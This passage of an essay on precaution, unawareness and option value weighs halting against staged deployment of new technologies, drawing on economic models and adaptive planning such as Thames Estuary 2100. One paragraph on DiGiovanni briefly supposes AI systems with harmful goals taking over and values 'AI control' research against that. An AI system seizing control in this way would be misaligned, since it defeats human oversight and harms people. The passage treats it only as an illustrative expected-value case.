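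In their main example, someone has to approve or reject a project and can first pay for a study of its hazards. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 100, the study costs 10, and she knows of a 20% chance of damage worth 50. As far as she can tell, the project has an expected value of 90, and the study would waste 10 because no result she can imagine would change her mind. But she hasn't thought of a more dangerous kind of project, and there is a 30% chance that this project is of that kind. The chance of damage would still be 20%, but the damage would be 2,000.

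| Plan | Value as she sees it | Value to someone who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 90 | −27 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless a serious hazard turns up | 80 | 53 |

Under the strong version of Grant and Quiggin's principle, she must exclude any plan that is open to bad surprises if a secure option exists. She would reject the project and score 0, which is better than −27. But this version also excludes the study, because the study might reveal a hazard and leave her 10 worse off than if she had done nothing. Grant and Quiggin find it perverse for a cautious rule to forbid investigation.

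Their modified version allows a plan open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback, meaning a way to limit the loss to less than the plan would gain if nothing went wrong. The study qualifies because it limits the loss to 10, and the plan would otherwise gain 80. They prove that the modified version does better than the strong one if the probability of a bad surprise is below 50%.

This result often favors staging over a halt. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, gives a pilot project as an example of a fallback. But the fallback has to limit the loss from hazards that nobody has thought of. A study on paper does this because it releases nothing. A pilot release of an organism that can spread may not limit the loss, and checking it against every known hazard would not show whether it does. In that case the modified principle would rule out the pilot but still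 allow research that releases nothing.

The argument's weak point is its induction. Grant and Quiggin say that past experience supports a claim if the claim was true at least once and the person knows of no occasion when it was false, so one bad surprise can be enough to support expecting another. This is a low standard, and they accept that it doesn't produce a probability. They also assume, without arguing for it, that the person has had bad surprises in decisions of the same class. With a radically new technology, people will disagree about which past decisions belong in that class.

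The model gives a more practical reason to put the burden of proof on those who propose a project. Suppose a company would receive a benefit of 100 from a project and bear none of the damage. It can pay 10 for a study that has a 30% chance of leading to rejection. If the regulator approves projects by default, the company makes 100 without a study and 60 on average with one. If the regulator rejects projects by default, the company makes nothing without a study and 60 on average with one. Requiring proof therefore gives the company a reason to look for hazards it would otherwise prefer not to find.

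### Expecting to become aware of more

Steele and Stefánsson still use expected value but include unknown possibilities in the calculation. Their decision table has a column marked "??" for whatever the decision maker suspects she is missing. She might prefer to go ahead in every state she can name and still prefer to abstain overall, because she expects the unnamed state to be bad. They think she can base this judgment on experience. For instance, a policy maker considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might recall that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have been harmful disruptions to nature and society.

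They also argue that people who expect to become aware of more possibilities should set their current probabilities to the average of those they expect to hold later. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a late harm at 2%. She predicts that in ten years, when people have thought of more ways for the technology to fail, she will put it at either 2% or 10%, with equal probability. She should say 6% now. In the original payoff table, staging was better than a halt only if the chance of late harm was below about 5.7%, so this correction would be just enough to switch her choice from staging to a halt. If she stuck to 2%, a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets that each seemed fair to her but together guaranteed a loss.

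A similar principle applies to preferences. Someone who wants to release a technology now, but predicts that she would oppose it if she were aware of more, should be willing to pay to stop her later self from interfering. Steele and Stefánsson think this seems irrational, because she would be paying to act on less information. This is a good reason to prefer plans that can be revised, and it seems to count against permanent bans as well as irreversible releases. Steele and Stefánsson compare the situation to driving defensively on a road with potholes you can't see.

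They make an exception for changes that would transform a person's basic values or way of thinking, because she may have no reason to defer to the person she would become. They suggest that geoengineering the whole planet could change a society in this way.

But none of this shows whether the expert should raise or lower her estimate of the risk. If she expected to discover that the technology was safer than it looked, she should lower her estimate now, by the same principle. The case for caution still depends on evidence that surprises tend to be bad.

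### How bad the unknown has to be

Dominitz and Manski try to show how much people would need to know about the "residual state", which covers every possibility without a name. They give each state, including the residual one, a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which measures how far it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to one, so a planner can take one climate model more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

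They then multiply payoffs by these degrees, which works badly with maximin. An impossible state has a degree of 0, so every option's weighted payoff in that state is 0. If all the original payoffs are positive, 0 is the lowest weighted payoff for every option, and the options tie because of a state that can't happen. Dominitz and Manski therefore concentrate on weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret.

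In the committee's table, give the safe state a degree of 1, the catchable harm 0.5 and the residual state 0.2. The weighted totals are:

- staged deployment: 1 × 80 + 0.5 × (−10) + 0.2*x* = 75 + 0.2*x*
- halt: 0.2*y*

The halt does at least as well as staging if 0.2 × (*y* − *x*) is at least 75, so its outcome in the residual state has to be at least 375 better than staging's. In general, the safe option does at least as well if its advantage in the residual state, multiplied by that state's degree of membership, is at least as large as its weighted disadvantage across the named states.

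Nobody can calculate *y* − *x* exactly, so Dominitz and Manski ask only for a lower and an upper bound. The halt is better if the lower bound is at least 375, and staging is better if the upper bound is below 375. If 375 lies between the bounds, the rule doesn't rank the two options.

| Bounds on the halt's advantage in the residual state | Weighted expected value | Weighted minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
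| 0 to 300 | Staging | Staging |
| 100 to 1,000 | No ranking | Halt |
| 400 to 1,000 | Halt | Halt |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | No ranking | Tie |

To justify a halt on weighted expected value, then, people have to set a minimum on the damage from something they can't describe. Believing that every surprise from a new technology will be bad isn't enough. With bounds of 0 and 300, the halt never does worse than staging in the residual state, but staging is still the better choice because the surprises are too small to outweigh its known benefits.

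Weighted minimax regret makes a halt easier to justify, perhaps too easy. In the second row, staging has a weighted regret of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 in the residual state, while the halt's largest weighted regret is 80. The result depends on the upper bound, so anyone who persuades others that a worse disaster is possible can change the recommendation. Hopster's requirement that threats first be plausible was meant to prevent this, but it is hard to apply to a threat nobody has described.

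The weighted sum also depends on how people divide up the named states. Suppose the committee splits the safe state into "safe in wet years" and "safe in dry years" and gives each a degree of 1. Staging's lead on the known states rises from 75 to 155, and the halt now has to be 775 better in the residual state, although nobody has learned anything new. This problem doesn't arise with probabilities, because the two new states would have to share the old one's probability. It doesn't arise with weighted regret either, because only the largest regret matters.

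Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to give the residual state any degree of membership. They plan to study whether real decision makers find such degrees useful. For now, their method is probably most useful for showing what someone who appeals to unknown harms has to assume.

### Pleasant surprises and familiar dangers

The last row of the table describes someone who thinks the unknown could favor either option. Grant and Quiggin accept that surprises can be good. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people go to film festivals partly to discover things they didn't know existed. When scientists first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, few people imagined that people would one day look up almost anything on a computer they carried in a pocket.

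Even an option that has been used for a long time can have unforeseen harms. Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, when coal was Europe's most common source of energy and some people thought importing it was a reasonable alternative. The greenhouse effect, which became widely known only in the 1970s, played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson use this case to show that people can choose well without knowing one of the best reasons for their choice.

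Quiggin responds that the secure option is whichever one is free of surprises, if there is one, and that it may not be what people are already doing. He argues that continuing to emit greenhouse gases could bring severe surprises, such as a sudden release of methane from the deep ocean or the tundra. By contrast, he thought economists understood the cost of cutting emissions fairly well. He estimated that a 90% cut between 2010 and 2050 would cost about 3% of GDP, and thought a large error was unlikely. On this view, the argument from unawareness can count against carrying on as before.

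Sometimes no option is secure. Grant and Quiggin say their principle is coherent only if there is a secure option, since it might otherwise rule out every option. A government that halts a technology must therefore have some reason to think it understands what life would be like without that technology.

### Suspending judgment

A more radical view is that unawareness doesn't favor caution at all. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers people who want the best overall consequences for everyone, including in the far future. They know almost nothing about the possibilities they have missed, and the ones they have thought of may be a biased sample. Eagerness to act may bring benefits to mind more readily, and fear of risk may do the same for harms. Even the possibilities they have thought of are often too vague to value.

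DiGiovanni concludes that one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable way of filling in the details, and that otherwise the two are incomparable. One example is "AI control", research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. Suppose this research cuts the chance that such systems take over by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point. If a future run by the AI systems is worth 0.7 and the human one 2.0, the research has a slightly positive expected value of +0.0058. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the expected value is −0.0122. DiGiovanni says these figures are guesses and thinks the evidence doesn't allow a more precise choice.

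On this view, nobody can estimate the total consequences of a halt or of any other option, so a committee with bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 should admit that it can't rank halting and staging by their consequences.

In a later post, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out, so we can't ignore them and decide on the known effects alone. If people discover a new way for a technology to do harm, they should probably change their view of what else they have missed, and there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to still cancel out after that change.

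A better reply is that people know more about one option than the other. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options when they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. A regulator who cares about public health over the next fifty years is closer to meeting these conditions than someone trying to improve the whole future of the universe. Farmers have grown ordinary wheat for thousands of years, so the remaining surprises in growing it are probably small compared with those from an organism nobody has released before.

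This only partly breaks the symmetry. Suppose experience shows that the unknown effects of a halt lie between −10 and 10, while those of staging lie between −1,000 and 1,000. The halt's advantage over staging could then be anything from −1,010 to 1,010, which still doesn't establish which option is better. Long experience narrows the range of surprises from the familiar option, but it doesn't show that the new option's surprises will be bad.

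A wider range of outcomes can still matter to people who give extra weight to worse outcomes. With the risk-avoidant weights from Buchak's example, an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000 is worth about −646, while an even chance of gaining or losing 10 is worth about −6. Such a person has a reason to choose the familiar option even if surprises are good as often as bad. DiGiovanni could object that the even odds are arbitrary, since nobody has evidence for them.

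There may also be some evidence about whether unforeseen effects are more likely to be harmful or beneficial. A company usually has good reason to look for its product's benefits, and Grant and Quiggin's model shows that it can also have a reason not to look for hazards. If companies act on both reasons, the effects that nobody has thought of will include more harms than benefits, because people have already searched harder for the benefits. This seems to be the best general reason to expect bad surprises from a new product. It is weaker where well-funded critics are searching for harms, and weaker still for publicly funded research whose scientists would gain as much from discovering a danger as a use.

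### Signs of a bad surprise

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect to have missed something when a situation is new or very complex, and they treat radical technological change as a prime example. This seems right, and it is a good reason to look harder before a release. But it only shows that surprises are likely, and gives little reason to assume they will be harmful. The same reasoning would have applied to early computer networks, which were about as new and complex as anything of their time.

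The ability to reproduce mainly affects how far an unexpected effect spreads and whether anyone can undo it. Australia's prickly pear moth could breed and spread without help, so it would have become a lasting pest if it had preferred native plants. Self-replication can make it impossible to undo a trial that would be acceptable if it were reversible, though it doesn't make an unexpected effect more likely to be harmful.

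Global reach has a similar effect. When a technology fails in one region, people elsewhere can help and learn from the failure. A slow harm may be harder to notice if everyone uses the technology at once, because there is no unaffected place to compare with. Widespread use can multiply an unexpected benefit just as easily.

There is little evidence that any of these features predicts bad surprises. Grant and Quiggin don't set out the history that their induction relies on, and Steele and Stefánsson offer only a few examples. Steel's cases of delay after early warnings give limited support, because someone had already named the hazard in each of them. A proper test would take a large group of past technologies, rate each one on what people could have known at the time, and then compare the good and bad effects that nobody foresaw. DiGiovanni proposes a related test for forecasting methods,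 which would compare how well they work across fields that differ in how often people have discovered considerations that changed their overall conclusions.

Even a careful count might overstate the unforeseen harms. Disasters lead to inquiries and lawsuits that record how little people knew beforehand, while people soon take unplanned benefits for granted.

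## The argument from keeping options open

There may be a reason to wait even if new technologies bring good surprises as often as bad ones. If people will know more in a few years, releasing a technology now that they can't later withdraw gives up the chance to act on that knowledge. The value of that chance is called option value.

Two papers introduced the idea in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied activities that may permanently damage nature and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict them somewhat. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry used the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk, so the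 argument doesn't depend on maximin or risk aversion.

Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives an investment example. A project costs 500 and returns 200 immediately. In the next period it will be worth either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and the discount rate is 10%. Investing now is worth −500 + 200 + 500/1.1, or about 155, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. But an investor who waits for the result will spend the 500 only if the project is worth 1,000, so waiting is worth ½ × 500/1.1, or about 227. The difference, about 73, is the option value. Treich points out that it would be zero if the investor could recover the 500, or if waiting brought no new information.

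Treich thinks governments made this mistake with the ozone layer. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but countries didn't agree to limit the chemicals responsible until 1987. In 1974 the costs of cutting emissions would probably have exceeded the expected benefits, but comparing them this way leaves out that ozone loss is hard to reverse and that the science was improving. The ozone layer is only one case, though, and people remember it because the warning turned out to be right.

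### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has a 0.9 probability of being safe. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is not, releasing it does 200 of irreversible damage. There is no discounting.

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, and never deploying is worth 0. Comparing only these two options by expected value leads to rejecting the technology for good. A third option is to wait one period, find out from outside research whether the technology is safe, and deploy it only if it is. This is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

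If people can learn only by using the technology, they need a pilot. Suppose they run one at a tenth of full scale for one period, and it always reveals whether the technology is dangerous. A safe technology yields 1 during the pilot and 10 afterwards. A dangerous one does 20 of damage before people stop it if harm scales with exposure, and the full 200 if it doesn't.

| Plan | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
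|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −200 | −2 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Pilot, harm scales with exposure | 11 | −20 | 7.9 |
| Pilot, harm does not scale | 11 | −200 | −10.1 |

Option value therefore favors a pause if time or outside research will reveal the danger. It favors a pilot if only use will reveal the danger and a small trial does little harm. If only use will reveal the danger and a single release can do all the damage, as some people fear with viruses altered in laboratories, the best choice is never to deploy.

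Option value does not support that permanent halt, because people can't learn anything without first taking the whole risk. The halt is the best choice here only because the benefits are small. If the benefits lasted ten periods instead of two, deploying now would be worth 70 and the pilot 61.9, since the pilot delays the benefits without reducing the harm. Anyone who still wanted a halt would need a different argument, such as one based on the worst case.

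The case for a pause is much less sensitive to the odds. If waiting reveals whether the technology is safe, it is the best choice in the two-period example whenever the chance of safety is below about 95%. At 94%, for example, deploying now is worth 6.8, so deploying looks worthwhile if waiting is not considered, but waiting is worth 9.4. This is useful under deep uncertainty, because experts who disagree about whether the chance is 60% or 90% can still agree to wait.

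*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two ways economists measure the gain. One, from the theory of investment, compares waiting with the best choice for someone who must decide now or never. In the 94% case, this gives 9.4 − 6.8 = 2.6. The other, called quasi-option value, measures what the information adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Without the information, that person would never deploy and would get 0, so the quasi-option value is 9.4. The first measure is the better guide to how much a society should give up to keep its options open.

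### How much a pause has to teach

As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if people can't reduce their ignorance. A pause that teaches only a little may not be enough either. Suppose research in the waiting period has a 50% chance of exposing the danger if there is one, and people go ahead if it finds nothing. In the original example this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = −1, which is worse than never deploying. The plan is worthwhile only if the research has more than a 55% chance of exposing the danger.

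A pause can also last too long. Each period of delay loses 9 in expected benefits, while learning the truth avoids an expected harm of 20. If the technology would be useful for ten periods, deploying now is worth 70. If people learn the truth after a pause of one period, the value rises to 81. A pause of two periods gives 72, but a pause of three gives only 63, which is less than deploying now. Supporters of a moratorium should therefore be able to say what people will learn during it and roughly when.

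### When the argument fails

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked when the prospect of better information should make people more careful now. If they face an all-or-nothing choice and going ahead is completely irreversible, better information can't change the value of going ahead, because they could no longer use it. It can only raise the value of waiting. The prospect of better information therefore always favors waiting, which supports a halt over full release.

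The answer is less simple when people choose how much to do, as they do in staged deployment. Epstein's condition concerns the marginal value of today's choice, meaning how much one more unit of it adds to the value of the best later plan, given what people believe by then. Better information spreads out those later beliefs, since evidence moves them towards one answer or the other. If the marginal value is a convex function of those beliefs, spreading them out raises its average or leaves it unchanged, and people should choose more today. If it is concave, they should choose less. If it is neither, better information could be a reason to choose either more or less.

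In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. Suppose a field will later be worth either 30 more as a farm than as a road, or 50 less, with equal odds. The farm is then worth 10 less on average, so a planner who learns nothing more would pave the field later anyway, and keeping it for now adds nothing. If she will learn which case is true before deciding, she can keep the farm in the good case and pave it in the bad one, so keeping the field for now is worth 15 on average. She should therefore pave less today than if she expected to learn nothing. Information that could never change her later decision would not affect how much she should pave now.

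But better information later can also be a reason to do more of something irreversible now. Epstein considers a person who divides her wealth between three periods and will learn more about the return on her savings before the second decision. Because spending is irreversible, she has a reason to spend less now and keep more to invest once she knows more. But the information also improves her prospects, which is a reason to worry less about the future and spend more now.

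The balance depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes gambles with a share of her wealth. A person with a value of exactly 1 would be indifferent to a gamble with an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth. The prospect of information makes her save more if her value is below 1 and spend more if it is above 1. Many people would surely refuse that gamble, which implies a value above 1, so the surprising case, in which she spends more, may well be the common one.

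Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a problem closer to the ones regulators face. In their model, people consume a substance that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up over two periods. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between the periods. They asked whether people should consume less in the first period because better science is coming.

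People who expect to learn more later should consume less now only if their prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. If *v* is the utility of consumption, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much people want to set aside when the future becomes riskier. Information has two opposing effects. It lets people adapt, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to cut consumption now. It also makes their later consumption more variable, because they will act on what they learn, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now.

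For someone with constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition is then equivalent to γ being less than 1, as in Epstein's savings example. Gollier and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient for a standard family of utility functions, for small risks, and when there are only two possible levels of harm. Outside these cases, they can always find examples where better information increases consumption and others where it reduces it.

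In their simulations, the odds of low and high damage start even, and research will move them to 70:30 in one direction or the other. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people can't remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. With γ at 2, the prospect of research raises consumption if there is no such limit, but with the limit the two effects oppose each other. Econometric estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can say with much confidence which case applies.

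Later papers differ in emphasis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier and Treich conclude in a later chapter that the general advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis.

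These results mean that we can't conclude from option value, without further assumptions, that a first stage should be smaller because people will soon know more. They concern only how the prospect of information should change behavior, so a very risk-averse society might still use little of a suspect chemical whether or not research was coming. They also don't affect the choice between a pause and an irreversible full release, where Epstein's simple argument applies.

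### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein bases a version of the precautionary principle on option value. When regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how likely it is or when it might come, they should be willing to give up something to keep their options open, but no more than the option value. In the 94% case, it would make sense to give up as much as 2.6 for the chance to wait, but not 3. This limit makes the irreversible-harm principle far milder than a rule against any chance of catastrophe.

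The principle needs a definition of "irreversible". Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs in only one direction. He distinguishes harm that takes away later choices, which is the subject of option value, from harm that destroys something distinctive and irreplaceable, such as a species. The second kind of harm may be a good reason for a halt even if nobody expects to learn anything by waiting. But that reason rests on a claim about what people should value, and the mathematics of option value provides no support for that claim.

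Sunstein also points out that the costs of precautions can be impossible to recover. A country that closes its coal plants early can't get back the money it spent replacing them if warming turns out to be mild. Regulators then have irreversible losses on both sides and must compare their size and likelihood. Gollier and colleagues cite a 1996 model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which countries can't scale back pollution controls once they have them. In that model, stronger early precautions are no longer the best policy.

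This objection probably applies less to a halt than to precautions that require a lot of building. A government can lift a halt by deciding to, but it can't recover all the money it spent on a wind farm. Still, research teams break up and companies move on, so a technology may not be ready when the halt ends. In the 94% case, losing only about 2.8 of the later benefit of 10 would make deploying now better than waiting.

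### If time reveals the danger

The two-period example assumes either that people learn everything by waiting or that they learn everything from a pilot. Economists have built fuller models on each assumption, mostly to study AI, and the two kinds of model lead to different conclusions.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". The damage is larger the more capable the technology is when the disaster happens, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

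In this model, society learns only by waiting. If a disaster is coming, its chance of striking stays the same each year until it strikes, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore evidence of safety. In the main numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

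The best policy is gradual adoption. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption usually speeds up as people become more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and that a sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

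On these figures, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years with the slower technology, or the first 9 with the faster one. The best policy in the model is therefore a long moratorium followed by staged deployment. But the initial halt is partly due to the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from using it early.

The faster-improving technology should take longer to spread because its potential damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. This result depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

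Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage. One remedy would be to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the chance of a disaster is low enough. This requires regulators to have some idea of where the harm would be worst, which they may not have if nobody has thought of the harm.

The assumption about learning is the weakest part of the model. It implies that people would discover the dangers of a technology nobody uses as quickly as the dangers of one that every company uses. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible when researchers can find the flaw in a laboratory, or when other countries keep using the technology and provide the evidence. But if the whole world stopped using a technology, twenty years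 without harm would be poor evidence that using it was safe.

### If only use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces this assumption with learning by doing. The model has two periods, and both benefits and harms are proportional to how widely people adopt the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Adoption across 30% of the economy, for instance, gives a 30% chance of discovering the harm.

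If people can reverse adoption, the best choice is to adopt fully at once or not at all. Suppose a technology yields 10 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does 50 of damage in each period of use. Full adoption has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 in the first period. But it reveals whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 70% chance that it isn't and people can gain another 10, so the total is −5 + 7 = 2. It is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn this, as long as the chance of harm isn't too high.

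Irreversible adoption leads to more moderate advice. If *x* is the share of the economy that adopts in the first period, *b* the benefit, *d* the damage and μ the chance of harm, the total value without discounting is:

(1 + *x*)(*b* − μ*d*) + μ*x*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*)

The first part is what people would get if they adopted the technology fully in the second period regardless of what they had seen. The second part is the gain from learning, which is largest when half the economy adopts, because a bigger trial is more likely to expose the harm but leaves fewer people to protect from it.

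Suppose again that the benefit is 10 and the damage 50. If nobody could learn, people should adopt the technology fully when the chance of harm is 19% and not at all when it is 21%. With learning by doing, the best first step is about 53% adoption in the first case and 47% in the second. Because learning makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder, the two would recommend nearly the same trial in this example.

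Gans also uses the same framework to work out how first-period adoption changes if people learn in a laboratory instead, compared with no learning at all. An optimist here is someone who thinks the expected benefits exceed the expected harms.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | More adoption | Less for an optimist, more for a pessimist |
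| In a laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn and whether they can reverse adoption. He thinks laboratory tests work well when the laboratory resembles the real world, as it does for many drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behavior in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still have broad effects once everyone uses it.

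Gans mostly considers harms like lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and leaves aside catastrophes. This matters because Gans assumes in the model that harm scales with exposure. If the smallest release could do all the damage, nobody would be left to protect after the trial, and learning would bring no gain.

Even when harm scales with deployment, learning by doing doesn't always justify a trial. In the original two-period example, suppose a pilot's chance of exposing the danger equals its scale, as in Gans's model, and that people deploy fully if it finds nothing. A pilot at one-tenth scale is then worth −8.3. The best pilot covers about 73% of the economy and is still worth −0.5, so never deploying is better. The one-tenth pilot would need at least a 56% chance of exposing the danger to be worthwhile. The case for staging an irreversible technology with a large possible harm therefore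 depends on small trials having a chance of exposing the danger that is far greater than their scale.

Keeping options open may also require having another design to switch to. Gans notes that companies tend to concentrate on a few designs, and that by the time a harm appears it may be too late to develop another. Public funding for less popular designs would make it easier to abandon the dominant one. This would preserve option value without a halt, but it wouldn't help if every design had the same danger.

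In practice, people learn about most technologies both by waiting and by using them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together to support a cap on how fast a technology scales up. Their model allows for side effects that become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. Asbestos may be an example, since Gollier and colleagues note that the risk of asbestosis seems to depend on the length of exposure. A one-year pilot with asbestos would have looked like a success. When a harm is that slow to appear, a trial would have to stay small for decades before the absence of observed harm was much evidence of safety.

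## The case for staged and monitored deployment

Many harms appear much sooner than those of asbestos. A small, closely watched release has an advantage over any amount of analysis in finding these harms, because nobody has to predict them first.

Suppose a society faces ten new technologies and knows that one is dangerous, but not which. Each safe one is worth 100, and the dangerous one would do 1,000 of damage if everyone used it. Releasing all ten gives 900 − 1,000 = −100. Halting all ten gives 0, because it gives up the nine safe technologies along with the dangerous one. Now suppose the society first tries each one at a twentieth of full scale and abandons any that does harm. If harm scales with exposure, the dangerous technology does 50 of damage before people stop it. The other nine yield 900, so the total is 850. Even if the trial has only a 50% chance of exposing the danger, the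 average total is 375, which is still better than halting all ten.

This argument is strong but, like the earlier case for a pilot, it works only if harm scales with exposure. If the dangerous technology did all its damage during the trial, the total would be −100 again.

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* defends staged deployment for technologies that could credibly help against climate change. It argues that regulators should use either ordinary risk-based rules or, where the potential harm justifies it, restrictions with strict monitoring and gradual introduction. For hydrogen, it recommends a stepwise and experimental approach rather than a yes-or-no decision.

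### Searching for the future that breaks a plan

Staging requires a plan for what to watch and how to respond. Robust decision-making is a procedure for producing such plans under deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, and by the standards of people with different values, rather than the best policy for the most likely future.

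Analysts run a computer model hundreds to millions of times, each time combining one guess about how the world works with one policy. They measure each policy's regret in each future, choose a promising candidate, and have the computer search for futures in which it fails. They revise the policy to deal with those failures and search again.

Lempert and his co-authors demonstrated this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They started with policies that speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount, and found none of them robust. They then tried a target called No Increase, under which emissions per unit of GDP would not rise after 2010 in either the rich North or the poor South. It looked good at first, but a search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in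 the past, and keeping to the target wrecked the South's economy. That future was extreme, but the target could also fail when the cost was only about three times the historical level.

The next version, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1% of GDP. It did well in nearly every future, but the computer found one where it failed because cleanup was expensive and people were very vulnerable to pollution. Relaxing the target in that future led to waves of epidemics. A looser target that nobody could waive did less badly, though the outcome was dismal under both policies.

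Lempert and colleagues consider probabilities only at the end. They then calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice, rather than estimating how likely those futures are. The 5.7% limit on the chance of late harm in the original payoff table is one such threshold. Experts who can't agree on the chance of late harm may still agree on whether it is above or below 5.7%.

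This procedure treats a halt as another policy to test, so it does not inherently favor staging. But Lempert and his co-authors note that robust policies are often adaptive, meaning they change in response to new information. Staged deployment is also adaptive, except where the harm appears too late for anyone to respond.

The analysts also asked a group of colleagues to imagine surprises and added these to the model. This is sensible because it reduces the number of surprises they overlook, but they can't think of every one.

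### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

An adaptive plan has to specify what would make it change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two planning methods that do this. A signpost is a measure that planners track to see whether the plan is working, and a trigger is the value at which they take an action they have already chosen. For a new pesticide, the signpost might be the number of bee colonies near treated fields, and the trigger a 10% fall, at which regulators suspend sales. Choosing the trigger in advance is useful because companies and farmers who come to depend on the pesticide will have a strong reason to explain away a decline in bees.

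Each action also has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Planners estimate this date in many scenarios, then draw the possible routes like a metro map, with lines for actions and stations where people can or must change to another action. The map helps them avoid early choices that lead to a dead end. In an illustrative study of Dutch water management, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing policy would be good enough for about 30 years, and that improving the current system would add about ten more.

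London's plan for tidal flooding, Thames Estuary 2100, shows how staging and monitoring work in practice. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check indicators such as population and the condition of flood defenses every five years, and update the whole plan every ten. Their 2021 review found that sea level rise had accelerated and defenses were deteriorating faster.

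They changed the plan as a result. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for raising defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Officials had favored two options for the barrier, but they now keep all the options open because the costs and benefits have become much closer. Some projections improved, including the loss of intertidal habitat by 2105, which fell from 1,200 hectares to 598.

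This is decent evidence that an institution can monitor a danger for a decade and change its plans in time. The new barrier arrangements must be working by 2070, so a decision in 2040 leaves 30 years to plan and build. But flood planners know exactly which harm they fear and can measure the water, which makes their job unusually easy in one respect. A new technology might do harm in a way nobody is measuring.

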